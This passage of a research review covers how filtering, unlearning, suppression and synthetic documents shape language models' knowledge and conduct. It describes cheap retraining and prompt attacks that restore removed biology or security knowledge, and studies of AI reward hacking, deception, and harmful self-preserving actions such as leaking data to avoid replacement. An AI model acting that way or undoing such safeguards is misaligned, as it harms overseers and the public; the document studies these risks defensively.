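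There is some dispute over why filtering lasts longer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that missing knowledge does not by itself make a model slow to retrain, and that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can disappear under a different attack. Their runs lasted 293 steps and they didn't repeat the experiment with harmless text, so the result of that experiment stands. But their work is a good reason to treat the 10,000 steps as a measure of resistance to particular attacks, not a guarantee.

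Other methods of unlearning after pretraining can also be reversed. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples fully restored knowledge that models had lost through RMU-type methods. Retraining on one of two dangerous subjects also restored some knowledge of the other, which is hard to explain if the method had erased each subject separately. Unrelated text restored nothing in those experiments, so not every method applied after pretraining is as fragile as circuit breaking was with the Wikipedia articles.

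*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training algorithm updates whole matrices of weights. For every unlearning method tested, this reduced how much of the removed text came back after brief retraining, and the best combination produced a model that stayed close to one that had never seen the text. But that retraining used only a tenth of the removed material. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearning methods over longer retraining runs and concludes that the knowledge eventually returns with all of them, and that they differ only in how fast this happens.

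### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An attacker can sometimes restore missing knowledge without changing the weights, by supplying it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each model the questions with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read a scientific abstract and answer a question about it, which is roughly what the developer wanted to keep.

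Circuit breaking did much better here. It disrupts the processing of the subject itself, so the models often failed to pick the right answer even when the abstract contained it. The two methods therefore complement each other. Models with both resisted prompts containing sample questions and manipulation of the activations better than models with either one alone. On the other tests, the combination did about as well as the better single method.

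No model withstood further training followed by questions with the abstract supplied. This is probably because the training removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provides the information that filtering removed. The two safeguards cover each other's weaknesses only while both are in place, and the developer of an open-weight model can't stop others from removing the circuit breaking.

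O'Brien and colleagues suggest that supplied documents pose limited danger, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This argument is reasonable for a model that answers questions one at a time, but weaker for a model that can work through a long technical task on its own, since it might make use of papers that its user can't follow.

For a closed-weight model, the same behaviour can be an advantage. A developer could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. This would reduce the damage filtering does to legitimate work, and the developer could withdraw access at any time.

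### Teaching false biology

Teaching a model falsehoods might make the missing knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude rewrite the risky papers in two ways, then mixing these texts into the midtraining of filtered models. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other was close to nonsense and replaced the real content with school-level material about the parts of a cell.

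The false papers seemed to slow later retraining slightly on the multiple-choice test, but they gave no benefit on other measures and often raised the filtered models' scores. The models could hardly have learned accurate answers from inaccurate papers. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, and so better at guessing. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a consistent account that a model could learn. A more carefully written set of documents might succeed, but the experiment gives no evidence that producing one would be worth the effort.

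### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the corpus as usual, then bring back some of the removed texts as examples of what the model should fail to predict.

An ordinary pretraining step makes the actual next tokens more probable. A suppression step does the opposite on a batch of the removed documents, making their actual next tokens less probable. Ignoring optimiser details, the weights θ become θ − η∇ℓ(kept text) after an ordinary step and θ + cη∇ℓ(removed text) after a suppression step. Here ℓ is the prediction loss, η is the usual step size and c makes the suppression step larger. The method takes one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, which adds about 2% to the computation.

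Pushing a finished model in this direction tends to damage its other abilities. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps that follow can repair most of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler alternatives, such as training the model towards uniform guesses on the removed text, but none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

One technical detail mattered a lot. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments and use it to shape the next one. When ordinary and suppression steps shared a record, the damage to medical prediction looked much greater at the end of pretraining, but nearly all the extra damage vanished within the first few steps of retraining. Biology also suffered badly. The main experiments therefore kept separate records. (This is also a good example of why a very bad score before tampering says little about durability.)

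Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus, and drew the suppression texts from the top 5%. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. In this comparison, they applied both RMU and DETER on top of document filtering.

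| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million | 1.03 billion | Compared with document filtering, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

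RMU added very little at any model size, while the benefit of DETER grew from a factor of three to twenty. The largest DETER model was also better than the RMU model at predicting ordinary text, and it lost about half as much in biology. Making a model bad at medicine therefore had a much more lasting effect when the developer did it throughout pretraining than when it was done at the end.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering has to begin early, but the results for suppression were more mixed. With 521 million weights, a model whose suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining needed 16 times as much retraining as a filtered one, compared with 13.5 times for a model suppressed from the outset. Starting early did less damage to biology, and this advantage widened as the models grew. The loss of resistance to retraining showed no steady trend with size. It was about 17% with 113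 million weights, 40% with 224 million and 15% with 521 million. The largest model wasn't part of this test.

Glarou and Jaggi suspect that early in training, a model hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppressing medicine then also suppresses features the subjects share. Larger models may separate them sooner. Starting suppression late is also less risky than starting filtering late, because the ordinary training text never includes the medical documents, so the model isn't learning medicine before suppression begins.

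Every method in the table failed during the researchers' attack, after very little retraining. DETER failed after 2.09 million tokens, which is roughly a million and a half words, or 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. When the researchers continued the retraining well past that point, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering, but by the end it matched the one with token filtering.

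Here 0.10 million tokens undid a filter, while 305 million weren't enough to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter. These token counts aren't comparable, though the ratios within each experiment are informative. The two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and phrasing, which takes little text, while the answers to specialised questions depend on particular facts. O'Brien's unfiltered model was also larger and had trained on far more text, so the filtered model had more to learn to match it.

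### Viral proteins and the effect of scale

Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so it matters whether filters get harder to undo as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. These models read proteins as strings of amino acids and learn to fill in hidden ones. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models then handled them.

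The filter had more effect on larger models, mainly because it limited how much they improved with size on viral proteins. In one test, a model predicts how mutations change a protein, and its ranking is compared with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Going from the smallest size to the largest raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.20, but the filtered model's by only 0.07. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

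These averages hide a good deal of variation between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the 3-billion-weight model's decline in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model's mutation predictions got worse. A filter can therefore look effective overall and still leave a model about as good as before on particular viruses.

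Training on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Recovery in predicting viral sequences took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for the model with 150 million weights and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion. The larger model was 20 times the size and needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation. Even 24 exaFLOPs comes to less than $80 of computing time and, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, about 0.4% of the computation used in pretraining. The restored models became slightly worse at other proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone from restoring the knowledge.

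The researchers had expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover, since they learn more from each one. Larger models did learn faster, but the filter had left them so much further behind that they needed more tokens. Language models don't clearly follow this pattern. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, though each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. Part of the difference may come from the training budgets, because the protein models all saw the same amount of data, while the larger language models saw more than the smaller ones. For now, the evidence that size alone could make filters durable comes mostly from protein models.

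### Does this much resistance matter?

The protein researchers also estimate that one full run of the attack on O'Brien's models would cost about $50. O'Brien's filtered models were still behind when the run ended, so the researchers go too far in describing this as enough to reverse the filter, but the estimate does show that the attack was cheap to try. O'Brien and colleagues concede the same about their own result, since anyone able to run 100 steps of training already has the equipment and skill to run several thousand.

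They defend filtering by arguing that text will be harder to get than computing power. They trained on the papers that experts had sorted for WMDP, and the whole collection, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Actually dangerous material should be even harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. They present filtering as protection against people who are short of data, and don't expect it to stop someone with plenty of good text.

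This is the best argument for caring about resistance on this scale, and it is partly convincing. The people who would gain most from a model's knowledge of biology know little biology themselves, so they would struggle to judge which papers a model would need. A government laboratory could choose them, but it has less need of the model.

Relying on it has several problems, though. The $200,000 paid for writing and checking an exam as well as for the papers, and an attacker doesn't need the exam. The papers came from a public archive. Viral protein sequences are mostly public too, so the protein study leaves the cost of finding them out of its estimate. The work also has to be done only once. If somebody restores the knowledge and shares the resulting weights, everyone else can download them without having to collect the data or do the training.

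Knowledge of computer security looks particularly hard to keep out of a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed security material from the corpus and the reinforcement learning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while trying to keep its general coding skill. The company said it didn't want an open release to extend what such models can do in hacking. But much writing about software flaws is public because defenders need it, so a shortage of data is unlikely to long delay anyone who wants to restore the knowledge.

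An attacker can also use a different model instead of the filtered one. Six other open-weight models of similar size all scored higher than O'Brien's unfiltered model on the multiple-choice biology test, some by more than 15 points. Filtering one model achieves little while an equally capable model that knows more is available for download. Filtering matters most when a model is well ahead of other open models, because someone who wants its stronger reasoning would have to restore the missing knowledge or supply it in the prompt. This benefit lasts only until an unfiltered model catches up.

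Closed-weight developers face less risk from retraining but can still benefit from filtering. Their classifiers will miss some harmful requests, and a user who gets past them will learn less from a model that lacks the facts. For open-weight developers, the value of filtering depends largely on how good an attacker's data has to be. If a few hundred badly chosen papers would restore the knowledge nearly as well as 24,000 that experts had sorted, the shortage of data would offer little protection. O'Brien and colleagues left that question to future work.

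## What does synthetic training data change?

Besides filtering a corpus, developers can add synthetic documents to it, mainly to shape how a model behaves. These documents describe how AI systems behave, and developers hope that a model trained on them will behave the same way. Adding text can't remove what a model knows about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on false biology papers, but this helped little.

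### How developers make the documents

The developer starts with a short description of the fact, rule or motive the model should learn. Language models then turn it into thousands of texts that look like ordinary writing.

For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to crews under a charter that takes no account of price. They combined 36 subject areas with 68 types of document, such as incident reports, meeting minutes and newspaper articles. A planning model chose a title, audience and summary for each document without seeing the charter, so the same plans could be used for a rival corpus about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew.

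Four models wrote the documents. Each prompt contained the full charter and specified one part of it to cover. The model then criticised and rewrote its own draft. One of the four also reviewed the documents and rejected any that misstated the charter or made up rules. Simple programs removed near-duplicates and documents that copied twelve words in a row from the charter. In the main batch, about four in five documents passed these checks. The team mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary text before training.

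The documents vary so much that the charter is almost the only thing they have in common, so that is what the model should learn from them.

A small amount of text can teach a model a fact. In *Propensities Please* (2026), training on 1,000 documents totalling two million tokens raised a model's score on open questions about invented facts from 0% to more than 80%. But a model that can recite a fact may not consistently act as if it were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this consistency in *Believe It or Not* and found that synthetic documents often produce it, but not always.

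### Why text about AI might shape an AI

A model that has only been pretrained just continues text. If that text contains "You are an AI assistant" followed by a dilemma, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, p(action | AI assistant, dilemma), based largely on the descriptions of AI systems in its pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues call this distribution over good and bad actions the model's alignment prior.

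The web has many stories about machines that lie to their makers or refuse to be switched off, as well as technical papers on how real systems might do the same. A model that has learned to predict such text could behave the same way when a prompt casts it as the AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

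For this to happen, general statements about AI systems must affect how a model itself acts. Hu, Wright and colleagues found early evidence that they can in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Their documents discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, or earn a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. None of the documents showed how to reward hack, yet training on them could raise or lower the rate of it.

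It is harder to tell whether ordinary web text has had this effect on the models people use. Turner himself calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea on four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

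The baseline model trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered model, the team deleted documents that contained certain search terms. Some terms were enough on their own, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer" (the design behind most language models, but also a piece of electrical equipment). Others counted only in pairs, such as "robot" together with "dangerous". The team wanted to catch all 230 of their sample texts about AI systems in conflict with people, even if that meant deleting many harmless pages. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to replace them.

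The other two models were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Other questions deal with sycophancy, deception and seeking power.

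Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the same questions. For each of the 2,671 questions based on essays and podcasts, they produced thousands of research papers, news stories, lectures, film synopses and other texts about an AI in a similar situation. The prompt gave the model the situation, the action the AI took and the one it rejected. The document had to explain the choice without repeating the wording of either option. Generating a billion tokens cost about $500. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, which they held out to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

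They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents late, either only during midtraining or in an extra run of one billion tokens at the very end. Half of the tokens in that extra run were synthetic and half were repeated from midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
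|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI, extra run at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
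| Misbehaving AI, extra run at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, filtering reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced them to 9%. The pattern was the same on the held-out questions. Adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points on the main questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

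### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation), which narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. The model trained on good documents throughout now chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, against 34.9% for the baseline. When a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. Filtering lost most of its advantage and was only four points better than the baseline.

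Post-training made every model trained on good documents somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between those documents, which dealt with deception and grabs for power, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests.

The late versions, which a developer can apply to an existing base model, gave mixed results. The extra run at the end used 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount in the full treatment. After post-training, the rate was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for using documents throughout training. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, the two rates were equal. But when the same 500 million tokens were spread through midtraining, the rate was 24.2%. Nobody has explained this difference, though it may be partly because the documents made up half of the text in the final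 run and only 1% of midtraining.

One surprising figure in the table is the 26.9% for the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout. After post-training, it did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But the model's rate of bad choices had already fallen sharply near the start of midtraining, before any post-training. The same documents also did clear harm when they were introduced late, so exposure alone can't explain the result. The result may not be a fluke, though. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that documents about misbehaving AI often helped a larger model as much as documents about well-behaved AI.

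Training on the good documents made the models somewhat less capable. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the baseline averaged 49%, the model trained with good documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two versions that added them late averaged 47%. With documents throughout, the score on everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while the instruction-following score did not change. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they can't say how much of this is chance.

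After further training on 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training. But all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as harmless because it helps developers find flaws in their training tasks. The documents did not stop a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways.

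### What two-option questions can measure

The baseline chose the bad option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random picking, so its result is weak evidence that web text had given it bad tendencies. It may often have failed to understand the question. It also favoured one position in the list more strongly than the other models did, which the team balanced out by asking every question in both orders. The late versions give better evidence that documents can change choices, because their rates of 1% and 74% are well below and well above chance.

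The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to act misaligned. This confirms that the options mean what the researchers intended, but it also means that a capable model can identify which answer the tester wants. A good score would therefore show little about how the model acts when nobody seems to be watching.

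The documents also closely matched the test. They described the same situations as the main questions, and the held-out questions came from the same writer in the same format. Good results on the held-out questions therefore show that the effect reaches new dilemmas of a familiar kind, but not that the model would act well while carrying out a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and their models were too weak for such tests. On a standard personality questionnaire, the documents made little difference to traits like agreeableness, which suggests a narrow effect.

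A stronger assistant might need the documents less. The ordinary seven-billion-weight Olmo 3, which never had this treatment, also chose the bad option 15.2% of the time. It trained on far more text and had fuller post-training. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI affects a model's choices, but it doesn't show how much the documents would add to a large developer's existing training.

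### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Many developers write a model specification, or model spec, which sets out how their assistant should behave and sometimes why. They usually train the model to follow the spec by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires. But any set of examples fits more than one rule, so the model may learn a rule the developer didn't intend.

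Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. (This is a different Li from the one who led the 4chan experiment.) The model then trains on conversations during fine-tuning.

In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples show an assistant that prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. The team wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences as a liking for affordable things and the other as a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the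 same cheese conversations.

The two models generalised differently from these conversations. The one trained on documents about affordability favoured cheaper art, clothes and transport. The other gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and applied a stricter test. Documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American whatever the later fine-tuning contains, and this would not show that they had changed the lesson of the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, let T be the share of answers that express the value, with D for the documents and F for the cheese fine-tuning. The documents change what the model learns from the fine-tuning if

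T(D, F) − T(no D, F) − T(D, no F) + T(no D, no F) > 0

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither treatment, 55% with the documents alone, 45% with the cheese conversations alone, and 75% with both. The combination then adds 75 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 15 points more than the two separate effects added together.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave twelve such sums. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been due to chance. Llama, the model Li and colleagues had used, gave a strong result for the American spec and none for affordability. The replication wasn't exact because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and the team trained each version only once. Still, the cheese example seems to work less reliably than the original experiment suggests.

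### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues then tried the method on more serious misconduct. In their test, the model runs a company's email, where messages indicate that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec they wrote about this kind of temptation explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and borrows from Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning used only short conversations with a single reply and no email tools, so the test was very different from the training.

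The table shows how often two models from Alibaba's Qwen family took harmful actions. It has two figures for each model because Baines and colleagues repeated the test on the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
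| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. With Qwen3, fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the documents reduced harmful actions by only about three more points in the repeated test. The documents helped more when the fine-tuning examples left out the assistant's reasoning. This could be useful to developers who prefer not to train on a model's written reasoning because they want to check it later for signs of trouble.

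The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations, with 41 million tokens of documents each time. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents needed about a fortieth of the conversations to do as well as one that wasn't. For Qwen3, the fraction was a sixtieth without written reasoning and a tenth with it. These fractions do not count the documents. The reduction is most useful when good conversations are expensive and documents are cheap, as when people have to write or check the conversations. With the largest fine-tuning set and written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference.

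The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reason for each rule and one that split the rules into many detailed ones. Both longer specs gave better results. Explaining the reasons was particularly effective at stopping models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

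The effect is easy to weaken, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions by the Qwen2.5 model with the documents rose from 6% to 31%. A model without the documents reached 65%, so the documents still offered some protection. At 20% contradictory examples, the model with the documents acted harmfully as often as one that had never trained on the spec. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

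This matters especially for flattery. If raters sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, each such rating is a small counterexample to a spec that requires candour. It would not be surprising if two per cent of ratings were like this. Documents about candour would probably work much better if the developer also cleaned up the ratings.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

Tice and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding good documents to the filtered corpus. Before post-training, the combination did slightly better than good documents alone, with the model making bad choices 4% of the time compared with 9%. After post-training, the combination did no better, at 15.6% compared with 13.2%. Filtering out a tenth of the corpus therefore added almost nothing to the benefit of the good documents.

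The good documents probably work better because they also contain the bad option. In most of them, an AI considers deceiving someone or seizing an advantage, and the text explains why it decides not to. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. On a test of traits like narcissism and psychopathy, it gave more answers showing those traits than the unfiltered model did, apparently because it was closer to guessing. Maini and colleagues' finding that it is better to rewrite harmful pages than to delete them is consistent with this explanation.

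The comparison is biased towards adding documents, though, because the team wrote the good documents to match the test, while their filter deleted neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the bad. A filter that removed only stories of treacherous machines might have done better. The team also tried midtraining on more general stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these helped far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. The stories may have been too different from the test, or too much of their text may have been plot and scenery.

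Baines and colleagues' results with an invented charter show how much this closeness matters. Their documents covered seven of the charter's rules, but the fine-tuning examples covered only five of them. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without working through any cases. So developers who add documents still have to foresee which situations matter, much as developers who filter data have to foresee which subjects are dangerous.

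Li and colleagues removed nothing from the corpus, so their study can't show whether adding documents works better than filtering. It suggests that documents are most useful when they give reasons and later training is consistent with them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also reports some success with documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude.

For flattery, adding documents seems more promising than filtering. In these documents, an AI is tempted to praise a bad poem and explains why it gives an honest opinion instead. Such documents are easier to produce than a filter that can recognise insincere praise. Neither study measured flattery separately, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

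## How early must safety data be added, and does its effect last?

Tice and colleagues found that a short run on good documents at the very end of training worked almost as well as including them throughout. If that is generally true, a developer can keep its base model and add safety data in a short late stage. But several groups suspect that what a model learns late is superficial and that the next round of training will remove it. To find out, researchers have to vary when they add the data, then train the finished models on something else and test them again.

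### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They reused safety data from Maini and colleagues, who had used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger and to turn the worst ones into conversations where an assistant refuses. Some versions of the training data also had warning tags scattered through harmful text.

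One schedule included this material from the start. Two others began with web text rated as safe and added the material after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth used only the safe text. Sam and colleagues measured the attack success rate after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further training on school mathematics.

With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest both before and after instruction tuning. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe at the end of pretraining. After the mathematics training, a start at about 20% gave the best result. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the model away from risky continuations, starting at 0% was usually best, though models with later starts were still more resistant to prompts optimised by an algorithm to break them.

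There was therefore no single best time to add safety data. The February 2026 revision of this work doesn't support a general rule that earlier is better, though later papers have cited the work as evidence for one.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a grasp of language and general facts before it can learn more than crude rules about safety. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their design makes it hard to test because the models that started earlier also saw more safety material. They point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results, but timing and quantity could still have had opposing effects. The error bands on the attack results come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't show how much the results would differ if the models were pretrained again.

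Adding safety data early had smaller benefits too. The models' activations separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly, and the models were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. General ability did not suffer. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% when safety data was added from the 0% point and 35.6% when it was added from the 60% point.

A developer can wait a while before teaching a model how to behave, but needs to filter out unwanted facts from the start, because Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when it started late.

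### Moral comments from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the amount of safety text fixed and varied only its timing. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and human dignity. They then had a language model write short first-person comments on the beginnings of web pages, citing any articles that applied.

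The comments averaged 53 tokens. The team inserted each one at a random point in its page, after a marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in the finished model. This was meant to make the model learn the comments as the assistant's own views. The model could not use the comment when predicting the rest of the page, so it still learned ordinary web text much as before. The team added comments to about 10% of documents, made up of every page that a classifier had rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments made up only 0.55% of the tokens.

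The main experiment compared five models with three billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Two had no comments, and one of these also did not learn from the harmful pages. Of the other three, one had comments throughout pretraining, one had the same comments only in midtraining, and one had them in both stages. The team then fine-tuned all five models on the same 300,000 conversations, whose answers it had written in the style of the comments.

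In one test, the models had to choose the action that fitted the constitution. In one question, the organiser of a town composting scheme wants more households to join. The right answer is to publish real figures on the scheme's benefits, and one of the wrong answers is to shame people who haven't joined. On the hardest questions, the model with comments throughout scored 14 points higher than the one that had them only in midtraining.

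The gap was larger on dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, a person asks an AI directly what it is, and the AI can admit to being an AI or conceal it in the hope of being more useful. Comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 18 points compared with no comments, and by 19 points compared with comments only in midtraining, which brought no improvement here.

The results were different when the models were attacked. All three models trained with comments resisted harmful requests better than the two trained without them, but comments in midtraining worked at least as well as comments throughout. Minder and colleagues think that recent exposure may strengthen the refusals a model learns in fine-tuning. If so, adding the data late could be enough for a developer that mainly wants reliable refusals, but changing a model's choices more broadly would require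 adding it earlier.

The one exception was in dilemmas about whether an AI should accept changes that people make to it, where the model with no comments behaved best. This was only one of seven categories, some of them small, but a developer that expects to correct its model later would want to look into the result.

Leaving out the harmful pages brought none of the benefits of the comments. This agrees with the earlier evidence on filtering for conduct, but the filter was crude. A stronger model rechecked 975 pages with the worst rating, confirmed the rating for 2.7% and considered 61% harmless. In a more informative test with smaller models, the team kept all the comments but stopped training the model to predict the harmful pages around them. Its score on the constitution questions fell to about that of a model trained without comments. The model seems to benefit from learning the harmful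 text and the objection to it together.

### Overlapping error bars

In its first results, from models with 1.7 billion weights pretrained on 100 billion tokens, the team reported that adding comments throughout pretraining made a model harder to attack than adding them in midtraining. A reader objected that the error bars for the two models overlapped. Much of the difference came from one set of prompts, on which attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the midtraining model and never against the model with comments throughout pretraining. The set contains 50 prompts in the full paper, so 6% would be three successful attacks. Attacks from that set also never succeeded against the model with no comments, so the comments probably do not explain the difference.

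Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap. Suppose each score has a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals overlap whenever the scores differ by less than 2 × 1.96s, or about 3.9s. But if the scores are independent, a difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. A difference of 3s, for example, meets both conditions.

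Still, the reader was right that the evidence was thin. The team added error bars, acknowledged that some overlapped, and looked for harder tests. The claimed advantage disappeared with larger models and eight sets of attacks.

The advantage in the dilemmas is much larger and is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But the error bars don't cover variation between training runs, and one unusual run could account for part of the advantage. Minder and colleagues also argue that starting early becomes more valuable as pretraining grows, because its lead over midtraining on the dilemmas was only about four points in the smaller models. A comparison of only two scales is weak evidence of a trend, especially when the models differed in both size and amount of text.

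The benefit of an early start also depended on the later fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers to the same prompts, instead of answers in the style of the comments, most of the advantage on the dilemmas was missing. Some of what the model learned in pretraining did last through fine-tuning, though. When the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article, the model with comments throughout still cited it about a fifth as often as usual, while the model without comments never cited it.

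### Further training on unrelated subjects

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) summarises recent studies as finding that safety learned in pretraining survives later fine-tuning substantially better than safety added only in post-training. The results of individual experiments are more mixed.

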